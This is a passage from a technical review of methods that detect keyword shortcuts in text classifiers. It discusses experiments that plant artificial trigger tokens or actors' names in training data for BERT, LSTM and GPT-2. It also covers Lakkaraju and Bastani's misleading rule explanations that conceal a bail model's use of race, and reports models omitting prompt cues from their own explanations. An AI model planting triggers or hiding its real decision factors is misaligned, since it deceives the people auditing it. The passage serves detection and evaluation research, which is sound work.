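Zhang and colleagues use the first kind of edit to check the phrases that passed their correlation filter. They take a phrase out of a training text and keep the remainder if the classifier is nearly undecided about it. With p as the probability of one of the two labels, the condition is:

|2p − 1| < tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, p must lie between 45% and 55%. They then insert the tested phrase into the gaps of many such remainders and apply the 0.7 threshold to the average score for the rule's label. The table shows how many correlated phrases passed for the BERT classifiers.

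| Collection | Correlated phrases | Accepted as rules | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 228 | 154 | 68% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 67 | 17 | 25% |
| MultiRC | 130 | 127 | 98% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 79 | 77 | 97% |

On the Stanford sentences, the check rejects most candidates, so it clearly provides information beyond correlation. On MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER, it rejects almost none. Perhaps the classifiers really use nearly all of those phrases, or the edit itself might push the classifier towards the rule's label.

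The edits used in this test can garble the text, which might itself affect the classifier's output. To test the rule "'t seem to → negative", the program produced "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". The added phrase broke the sentence, and a classifier might lean towards "negative" for any broken sentence. In a MultiRC example, the program inserted "of the world trade center" into the middle of a passage about floodplains. A classifier could sensibly output "false" when the passage supporting an answer no longer makes sense, and all three published MultiRC examples have the label "false".

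A simple control would be to put random phrases of the same length into the same gaps. A score of 0.7 for the tested phrase would be good evidence that it matters if the random phrases averaged 0.5, but weak evidence if they averaged 0.65. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison.

Using texts that the classifier scores near 50% also makes the test very sensitive. A phrase needs to add only 0.85 to the log-odds to raise a text's probability from 50% to 70%. In a review that the classifier considers 5% likely to be negative, the same increase raises the probability to about 11% and leaves the label unchanged. A rule can therefore pass the test and still rarely change the label of a real review. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their neutral contexts may differ from the training texts as a whole.

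The average can also hide failures. A phrase that scores 0.98 in 60% of the altered texts and 0.30 in the rest averages 0.71. It passes even though the classifier gives the opposite label in 40% of the texts.

### Agreement with other explanations

Zhang and colleagues also report a score they call faithfulness, which measures whether a rule agrees with explanations of single predictions from LIME and ExPred, a system that selects the parts of a text that support a label. For each text that contains the rule's phrase and gets the rule's label, they rank the tokens by importance according to LIME or ExPred. The score is close to 1 if the phrase's tokens rank highest.

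High scores are fairly easy to get. In their own example, the text is "a b c", the tokens have importances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the phrase is "a b". Only "b" is among the two most important tokens, yet the score is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 / log₂ 3) = 0.89

They compared the 15 phrases with the widest coverage before and after the check in undecided texts.

| Average agreement | LIME, unchecked | LIME, checked | ExPred, unchecked | ExPred, checked |
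|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| Stanford Sentiment | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

The largest improvement is 0.045, and for film reviews the agreement with LIME falls slightly. This may be partly because only three of the 130 MultiRC candidates failed the check, so the two lists of 15 probably share most of their phrases. But the score barely separates phrases that passed the check from phrases that are merely correlated, so it isn't good evidence that the check finds the phrases the classifier uses.

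Agreement with another explanation is weak evidence that the classifier depends on a keyword, because that explanation may be wrong. Agreement with ExPred also partly reflects how plausible the keyword seems to people, because ExPred learns from passages that people marked as reasons for a label.

### Removing a pattern and keeping the label

Ravuru and Srivastava use the other kind of edit. Their method, UNMASK, has five stages:

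1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. Each comes with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description.
2. **Filtering.** A program keeps patterns that have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 with some label and pass a corrected significance test. They must do so in 70% of the sample and again in the other 30%. The program then selects ten patterns with a good combination of odds ratio, coverage and label precision.
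3. **Screening.** The program looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern survives if the classifier gives these texts the pattern's label more often than it does texts without the pattern.
4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended label.
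5. **Measuring.** The program compares the classifier's probability for the pattern's label before and after the edit.

For each text, the measurement is:

change = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A negative change means that removing the pattern lowered the classifier's confidence in the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average change is below −0.03, a drop of more than three percentage points, and the p-value is below 0.01.

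For natural language inference, the method started with 625 candidates from 5,000 examples. Checking the code and removing duplicates left 172, and the filter selected ten. All ten passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, so that stage did not change the result.

When a pattern is written as code, anyone can run the same definition on new texts, but the code can differ from its description. One sentiment pattern is supposed to match "favorite" near a negative word. Its code accepts any review that contains "favorite" and the letters "no" anywhere in the text, even inside words like "know" and "another". Nearly every full-length review contains those letters, so in practice the pattern only checks for "favorite".

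The edits can also miss part of what they should remove. In one example, the second sentence says that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code counts the negation pattern as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of words. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "no", this edit will understate how much BERT depends on negation.

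### Nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa

The table shows the results for the ten inference patterns. The changes are averages over three training runs. They appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's changes were under three points for several of the patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Texts compared | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
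| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
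| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

Several of the nine patterns confirmed for BERT reflect the same shortcuts. Three measure shared words, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length. Earlier researchers had found that models of this kind use shared words and negation, so it is a good sign for the method that it recovered those clues without being given them in advance.

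The last pattern's odds ratio of 10.01 is based on very few examples. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated it on the held-out 30% of their sample, about 1,500 pairs of sentences. The published coverage, precision and p-value are all consistent with six pairs containing the pattern, five of them contradictions. The odds of a contradiction would then be 5 to 1 with the pattern and about 1 to 2 without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 10. If one more pair had contained the pattern but had a different label, the odds ratio would have been about 5.

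The test of dependence also had few examples. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that 27 texts give a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at a significance threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold they actually applied, the chance is only about 14%, and reaching 80% would take about 120 texts. They suggest that the models don't use the pattern, but "not confirmed" is a safer description.

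### How far to trust the edits

A person checked 100 of the accepted edits, half from the inference data and half from a collection of online comments. The edits left the correct label unchanged in 94 cases and removed the pattern in 98. The label stayed the same in 49 of the 50 comments and 45 of the 50 inference examples. The inference errors were mostly small shifts in meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

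Even a few such errors can matter because the effects are averages. Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowers its probability for "contradiction" by 50 points in those cases. If nothing changes in the other nine, the average change is −5 points, which is larger in size than the three-point minimum even though the classifier's predictions changed correctly. Because only 50 edits were checked, the true error rate for inference could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

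Both models classified the same edited texts, so if changed labels explained the whole effect, RoBERTa's probabilities should have fallen too. They hardly moved for the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, so BERT probably does depend on something that those edits removed. This argument doesn't apply to the six patterns confirmed on both models, though the shared-word patterns had effects of 11 to 15 points, which are harder to explain by changed labels alone.

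It is less clear which pattern caused the change in probability. When a text contains several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together, and the program assigns the full change to each pattern removed. If removing "no" alone would lower the probability by ten points, but removing it with another pattern lowers it by twelve, both patterns are assigned twelve points. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each measured effect as an upper bound on what the pattern contributes by itself.

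This holds when the patterns all shift the label's probability in the same direction. If the edit also removes a pattern that had been lowering that probability, or adds a substitute such as "cannot", the effects partly cancel and the measured change may be too small. The figures are best read as the effects of whole edits.

### Toxic comments and single-word lists

The task for the comments was to decide whether each one is toxic. The collection, CivilComments, also records whether a comment mentions any of eight identity groups. The method didn't use that information, but six of the ten patterns it found contain words for religious, racial or other groups. Together, these six cover every group except men and women. Removing the patterns lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 to 67 points in one of its training runs, and all ten passed for both models.

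Ravuru and Srivastava then repeated the BERT test with edits that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine patterns passed again, and only a pattern of interjections failed. Removing it together with other patterns had produced a change of 24 points, but removing it alone had no significant effect (p = 0.068). A large effect under joint removal can therefore come mostly from the other patterns.

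To see whether a simpler search would have done as well, they compared their patterns with the ten single words with the highest PMI. All ten were insults, and none named an identity group. They used each set to select balanced training examples and retrained BERT's last layer on them. The table gives the average accuracy and the accuracy on the combination of group and label that the classifier handled worst.

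| Patterns used for balancing | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 59.0 | 92.6 |
| Ten single words | 64.8 | 90.4 |
| Single words that passed the statistical filter | 68.2 | 90.5 |
| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1 | 89.7 |
| Nine patterns confirmed by single removal | 71.8 | 91.0 |

The nine confirmed patterns gave the highest worst-group accuracy, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with groups labelled by hand. Most of the gain seems to come from finding better patterns rather than from testing dependence. Using all ten patterns, including the one that failed alone, gave 70.7%, and the difference between nine and ten patterns was smaller than the variation between training runs.

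The UNMASK patterns' advantage also depended on the training method. With product of experts, they reached 66.0% accuracy, while the single words reached 69.3%. Better accuracy after retraining is only indirect evidence of what the original classifier depended on, and the editing test checks this more directly.

### Sentiment words and the two tests

On sentiment, by contrast, BERT depended on none of the thirteen patterns of opinion words that were common enough to test. The average change was only −0.26 points for the five patterns from the Stanford sentences and −0.67 points for the eight from IMDB film reviews.

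Ravuru and Srivastava expected this. They argue that opinion words express what the label measures, whereas shared words have no logical connection with entailment. They treat the zeros as a sign that the test works, and at one point describe the shared words as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

That last conclusion doesn't follow, because the edits had to keep each review's opinion. For example, "The worst film of the year" might become "I have regretted no other ticket this much". A classifier that gives "worst" a large weight can still label both versions negative, because each contains enough evidence for that label.

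In another experiment, however, they used a method called LEACE to erase information about the eight patterns from BERT's internal representations of the IMDB reviews, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The drop doesn't prove that BERT relies on the eight patterns themselves, because the erased information overlaps with sentiment in general. But it would be hard to explain if the model ignored opinion words.

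The toxic comments also weaken the explanation for the zeros. Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity about as directly as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion, yet removing them had the largest effect of any pattern, 67 points for BERT. A comment without its insults may still be toxic but less obviously so, or it may contain less other evidence than a film review does. Either way, a classifier can pass this test on a word that is relevant to the label, so passing doesn't prove that the word is a shortcut.

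The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' test. If a good classifier is undecided about a review, adding "worst" should raise its score for "negative". The rule "worst → negative" could therefore easily pass the test even if nothing is wrong with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't try to separate spurious rules from genuine ones, and they left that judgement to people.

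| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase raises the score in undecided texts | The phrase can push the classifier towards the label | Whether it decides the label of real texts, and whether the classifier is right to use it |
| Removing the pattern lowers the probability, although the correct label stays the same | The classifier responds to something in the original wording | Which of the changes is responsible, and whether the edited text is simply less clear |
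| Removing the pattern has little effect, and the correct label stays the same | The classifier can do without this wording | Whether it uses the words when they are present |

Simply deleting the keyword, with no instruction to keep the label, would answer the last question more directly. If deleting "worst" from short reviews lowers the predicted probability of "negative", the classifier uses the word, though the word may be legitimate evidence of a negative review.

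### The objection that edited texts are unnatural

All of these tests run the classifier on artificial texts. Critics object that the output may change mostly because the input is strange rather than because of the keyword.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly disagree. They argue that once a classifier is trained, the edit certainly caused the change in output, since nothing else changed. But they question what that change means, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its training data. On input unlike anything in that data, the output may instead depend on the model's random starting values.

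Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces the word with a mask marker and records how the output changes. The model never saw the marker alone during this training, so its output for the marker is arbitrary, and every importance score depends on that output.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add copies of texts with most of their tokens removed at random to each training batch. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had selected as most important lowered the probability by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 points in the retrained ones. Much of this difference may arise because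 incomplete texts were unfamiliar to the ordinary models, although the retrained models may also have learned to make better use of the remaining words.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this idea. They mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch, then use a statistical test to check that masked texts are no longer out of distribution for the model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to make edited inputs less out of distribution. These methods suit people who are about to train a classifier. Applying them to a classifier already in use produces a different model, and a keyword rule confirmed on the new model may not hold for the old one.

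The objection seems more serious for some classifiers than for others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tested two versions of the language model Gemma-2b on sentences from film reviews, one fine-tuned for the task and the other a general model that follows instructions. It counted an edited sentence as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The ranges in the table cover three ways of choosing which words to change.

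| Edit | Unusual to the fine-tuned model | Unusual to the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the words | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replacing them with a marker for unknown words | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Having a fine-tuned language model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–11% |

For the general model, crude edits produce mostly abnormal text, and fluent rewriting nearly eliminates the abnormality. The fine-tuned model treats all the edits as ordinary. This is reassuring for keyword rules, which usually describe fine-tuned classifiers. But fine-tuning could also have made the model worse at telling normal sentences from broken ones, and then its low abnormality figures would be weak evidence of how it classifies the edited sentences.

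### Comparing edits with other edits

Researchers who can't retrain the classifier can still compare the effects of different edits to the text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the words an explanation marks as important, remove the others, and check how much of the prediction remains. They do the same with 50 random word sets of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats.

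In 18 of 56 tests on English texts, the "important" words did worse on average than the random sets. Without this comparison, a large drop in probability after removing the "important" words could have looked like proof that they mattered, even if removing any other words would have lowered it just as much.

The type of edit also mattered. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, one model's explanations for an inference task had a win rate of 86%. When they replaced those words with words from other examples, the win rate fell to 43%, worse than chance. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching the edit changed whether there was positive evidence for the explanations. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because deletion leaves so little of the text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both edits and trusting results on which the two agree.

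We could easily add these controls to a keyword test. For "manager → negative", we could delete "manager" from reviews that contain it, delete a random word of similar frequency from the same reviews, and compare how much each deletion changes the classifier's output. We could then repeat the test, replacing the words instead of deleting them.

A different control is needed when a language model rewrites the text, because the rewrite often changes more than it should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers to help train it. The researchers added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

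They solve this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the vowel, and they compare the two rewrites, both of which have correct spelling. In the example, both score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero, as it should be. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and that they simply add to the score.

Reber and colleagues also tested this on a sentiment classifier. They selected film reviews so that long ones were more often positive, which made length look important in a plain comparison of scores. When they rewrote each review once to change its length, the estimated effect was close to zero, but it drifted as the link between length and sentiment became stronger. With two rewrites, the estimate stayed near zero.

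Ravuru and Srivastava compare each edited text with the original, so the effects they measure may partly come from other changes GPT-4o made while rewriting. They could put each pattern back with a second rewrite and compare the two rewrites. This wouldn't fix edits that change the correct label, but it would cancel out general changes of style.

A language model's rewrite can look natural to a person and still differ from human writing in ways that affect the classifier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that texts written by language models may contain hidden patterns that other language models respond to, and gives models' preference for their own style as an example.

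### Patterns that nobody tested on a model

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages of their method on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. In one part, answers of more than 300 words were rejected much more often (odds ratio 6.4). In the safety part, refusals of requests for personal information were strongly associated with being preferred (odds ratio 161). In mathematics, answers containing the phrase "step by step" were more often preferred.

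They describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't run any reward model. The odds ratios describe only the collection. It is meant for evaluation, so a reward model may never have trained on it and may have learned none of these links. Some of the links are also desirable, because refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer.

We can find out whether a reward model depends on such patterns only by editing answers and scoring them again. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes edits that add or remove one feature of an answer while changing as little else as possible. Its experiments use an actual reward model and compare these edits with untargeted ones.

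## Whether methods and people can tell real rules from false ones

Methods for extracting rules are hard to grade because nobody knows which keywords an ordinary classifier depends on. Researchers can create a known dependence themselves. They add an artificial keyword to some training texts, give those texts the label the keyword should predict, and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier has learned the keyword, a good method should find it.

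### Planting a keyword and checking that it took

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed a test of this kind for salience methods, which score each token in a text by its importance to the prediction. Many ways of extracting rules start from such scores. The researchers had in mind classifiers of film reviews, which can learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

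They planted three kinds of pattern, using tokens that didn't occur in the original data. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, two tokens both appear in the text, and the label depends on which comes first.

To make a planted text, they took a real one, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the tokens, regardless of the text's content. A glowing review could be labelled "negative", for example. The planted texts made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token patterns, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by relying on that token alone.

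They then checked that the classifiers had learned the patterns by testing them on new texts that each contained one. Classifiers trained on the planted data labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Those trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary test texts, planting lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the problem.

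Bastings and colleagues used three collections: sentences from film reviews (the Stanford collection), full-length IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained an LSTM and a BERT classifier for each collection and pattern. They measured precision as the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the single-token pattern and the top two for the others. If the two planted tokens rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5. The table averages the results over the three collections.

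| Precision | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two together | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, two together | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, best setting | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

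No method did well everywhere. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every planted token in the LSTMs but fewer than half in BERT. Sushil and colleagues' first rule learner used a similar product, so its results on a small network don't reliably predict how it would do on BERT. A method that worked when the label depended on one token could also fail when it depended on two together. For the LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 with one token to 0.35 with two.

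Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a token is a long list of numbers, which researchers have to reduce to one score. Using the list's magnitude (its norm) worked almost perfectly for BERT, but using the average gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. The drawback of the magnitude for rule extraction is that it is never negative, so it shows that a token matters but not which label the token favours.

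Bastings and colleagues trained one classifier for each combination and ran each test once, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences are good evidence that a salience method needs testing on the kind of classifier and pattern it will be used for.

### Actors' names in a language model

The planted tokens in these tests were artificial and always indicated the correct label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names, which are closer to natural keywords. They took two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews and replaced some of the actors' names, so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. The table shows its accuracy when these names appeared in about 0.3% of the training set.

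| Accuracy (%) | "Positive" actor inserted | Original name | "Negative" actor inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative reviews | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

Naming the "positive" actor in a negative review made the classifier wrong two times out of three. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, it misclassified every review that contained the misleading name. The misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4% when names appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and 20% of those reviews carried the opposite label.

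Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. A few attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, responded strongly to the actors' names and pushed the output towards a label. To test this, they gave the model positive reviews with random names, but copied in the signals those heads receive from the "negative" actor's name. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the name itself was in the text, so these heads account for a little over half of the name's effect.

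They used this finding to build a detection method that traces the heads' early decisions back to particular tokens. They report that the method finds shortcuts effectively, and that switching off the responsible heads greatly weakens the effect of the names while changing little else. The experiment covers one small model, whose accuracy on unaltered excerpts was only 77%. A more accurate classifier might rely less on names.

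### The phrases planted for rule extraction

Zhang and colleagues tested their method by planting phrases at the start of training texts. Some were ordinary English, such as "this review is crawled", and others were strings like "contents gmina cornered hapoel". They planted the phrases in pairs, one for each label. They varied the share of texts that contained a phrase (20% or 80%) and the share of those texts that had the phrase's intended label (60% or 90%). A phrase counted as detected if it appeared in the extracted rules with the right label.

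The method found the planted phrases in every collection except the Stanford sentences when the phrases were frequent and strongly linked to the label. On MultiRC, which contains passages with questions, it found all of them. A strong link to the label helped more than high frequency.

The correlation filter explains much of this pattern. Suppose the two labels are equally common, each pair of phrases splits the planted texts evenly, and the classifier reproduces the training labels. Each phrase then has the following normalised PMI with its label:

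| | 60% have the intended label | 90% have the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases in 20% of texts | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Phrases in 80% of texts | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Raising how often a phrase predicts the right label from 60% to 90% makes it more likely to appear among the rules than making it four times as common does. A phrase that is right 60% of the time may also be correctly absent from the rules, because the text itself predicts the label much better and the classifier may never have learned the phrase.

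Zhang and colleagues did not run the check that Bastings and colleagues used. They cite their method's own faithfulness as evidence that the classifiers learned the planted phrases, but that evidence relies on the method being tested. Their test texts contained no planted phrases. Adding the phrases to those texts and counting how many outputs changed would have shown directly whether the classifiers had learned them.

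The effect on test accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the paper describes it in two different ways. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report an 18.8% drop in performance, next to the detection result for MultiRC. In the discussion of the results, they call the effect on test performance minimal and don't mention the 18.8% figure. Both statements could be true if 18.8% is the largest drop in any setting and most of the others are near zero. But Zhang and colleagues take the minimal effect as a sign that the phrases did not change the data much, which is hard to reconcile with a drop that large.

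Neither figure would prove much about what the classifiers learned. A large drop would suggest that they relied on phrases missing from the test texts, but a small drop wouldn't rule that out. Bastings and colleagues' classifiers followed the planted patterns almost perfectly and still lost less than a point on ordinary texts.

### Counting false alarms

A method can also reach a detection rate of 100% simply by accepting nearly everything. On the original MultiRC data, Zhang and colleagues' final check in undecided texts accepted 127 of 130 correlated phrases, so almost any planted phrase that passed the correlation filter would probably have counted as detected. On the Stanford sentences, the same check accepted only a quarter of the candidates. That might be why some planted phrases were missed there, though Zhang and colleagues give no explanation.

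A fair test therefore needs false rules as well as true ones. We could train a classifier on ordinary texts, then add a meaningless phrase to 200 of the texts it labels "negative" and confirm that its outputs stay the same. The phrase would then appear only in texts labeled "negative", but the classifier wouldn't depend on it. A method that reports the phrase as a rule is only counting how often phrases and labels occur together.

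*Would this change your answer?* (2026) includes such negative cases in a test of language models' own explanations. The researchers put a cue into a prompt, such as the user's opinion, and then asked the model why it gave its answer. In each setting, the cue was the right explanation in 150 cases and the wrong one in another 150. Before extra training, the models never mentioned the cue, so they missed every case in which it was the right explanation. When Claude Opus explained another model's answers, it gave the user's opinion as the reason every time, so it was right in all of those cases and wrong in all the others. Both results are no better than chance, but a test that counted only detected cues would have given Claude Opus a perfect score. Only one model, with 397 billion parameters and extra training, did better than chance in this setting.

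### From odd phrases to natural ones

Success on planted phrases may not carry over to the shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data, partly because those shortcuts can be rarer. Zhang and colleagues' phrases were in at least a fifth of the training texts, whereas the pattern of absolute words that Ravuru and Srivastava found in contradictions appeared in about 1% of them. The experiment with actors' names suggests that even rarer patterns can have a large effect, and a search with a high minimum support could miss them.

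Natural keywords can also be relevant to the correct label. If adding "contents gmina cornered hapoel" to a review changes the output, the classifier has made a mistake, but a good classifier should often respond to "no" or "never". A method can handle the nonsense phrase perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a response to "no" reflects a shortcut or normal use of the word's meaning.

A planted token also usually works alone, whereas in real reviews several words carry the same information and a classifier may use a little of each. Bastings and colleagues count hits among the top one or two tokens because they know the size of the pattern, but someone inspecting a real classifier doesn't know how many tokens to check.

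In tests on natural patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava's method recovered clues that earlier researchers had already found. Nobody has a complete list of the natural clues, so we can't work out how many the method missed.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a frequent, meaningless phrase that determines the label is the easiest kind to find. If a method misses such a phrase, there is little reason to trust it with rare or meaningful ones.

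### What four developers agreed on

People usually judge the finished list of rules, so it matters whether they can tell good rules from bad. Zhang and colleagues showed their rules to four machine-learning developers, who independently marked each rule that seemed a "wrong reason" for a prediction. A rule counted as wrong if it was impossible to understand, such as one containing only punctuation, or implausible for the task, such as "in its → positive".

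The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the four developers mark ten rules, agreeing unanimously on six and splitting three to one on the other four. Four people form six pairs, and three of those pairs agree in a three-to-one split. The observed agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8. If 24 of the 40 marks are "wrong", two marks drawn at random match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

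The developers agreed completely on MultiRC. On the climate claims, kappa was at least 0.54 for two of the three classifiers. For the LSTM trained on the Stanford sentences, it was −0.041, meaning slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa can be this low even when raters rarely disagree. For example, four developers might judge 19 rules, with 16 rules marked "fine" by everyone and the other three each getting a single "wrong" mark. Pairs of developers then agree 92% of the time, but kappa is −0.041, because raters who nearly always say "fine" would agree about that often by chance. The developers in this example have no shared view of which rules are wrong.

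Zhang and colleagues blame the low score on very short patterns, such as "n't → negative". That explanation is reasonable, because people who understand this rule equally well can still disagree about it. One developer may accept the rule because negation is relevant, while another rejects it because "n't bad" is praise.

The ratings don't show whether people can recognise a false rule. The developers saw only rules that had passed Zhang and colleagues' tests, from classifiers trained on the original data, so there was no known answer to compare their marks with. Complete agreement on MultiRC means that the same rules looked sensible to all of them. They could all reject "of the world trade center → false" without knowing whether the classifier used the phrase.

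### Accurate rules that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, started from a known answer. They built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 defendants. The records were tables rather than text, but the explanations were lists of if-then rules.

They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students clearly chose race and gender as the facts to leave out, and the facts they most wanted included were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of those two. One of its rules classed African American men who didn't pay rent as risky.

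Next they produced three sets of rules that imitated this model. The program could exclude chosen facts from the rules or give extra credit for including them. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of the imitations, along with the fidelity of those rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender appear | Wanted facts appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
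|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with both | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with wanted facts only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. With only about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the study gives little evidence about whether adding the wanted facts helped. The difference between seeing race and gender and not seeing them is far too large to be chance. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

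The researchers had warned the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but the warning made little difference, perhaps because it didn't explain what this implied. A rule list can leave out race and still match the model's outputs if other facts in the records are closely correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity.

The same could be done with keywords. A company that wanted to hide a toxicity classifier's dependence on the names of religious groups could exclude those names from the search and publish the remaining rules with their high fidelity scores. A keyword list could also hide such a dependence by accident. The ten words with the highest PMI in Ravuru and Srivastava's toxicity data were all insults, so a reader of that list would have had no reason to suspect that BERT also responded to identity words.

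Six other students could explore the bail model by asking for different sets of rules, including rules that showed how it treated people of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. The group is too small for a reliable percentage, but the result fits the idea that people were misled because they couldn't see relevant information.

### Fidelity, satisfaction and speed

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) measured how well explanations match a classifier and how people react to them. The classifier was a linear model trained on word counts from IMDB reviews. Two of the explanations were surrogates for the whole classifier: a decision tree, which gives rules, and a logistic regression, which gives weighted words. The other two, anchors and LIME, explained single predictions.

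In the user study, 42 people recruited online classified short texts as positive or negative, sometimes with an explanation as a hint. They then rated all four explanations of one prediction from 1 to 5 and picked the one they trusted most. The fidelity figures are for surrogates that used 10,000 words.

| Explanation | Fidelity | Average satisfaction | Picked as most trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
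| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 3.04 | 27 people |
| Decision tree | 0.76 | 2.96 | 9 people |
| Anchors | – | 2.62 | 1 person |
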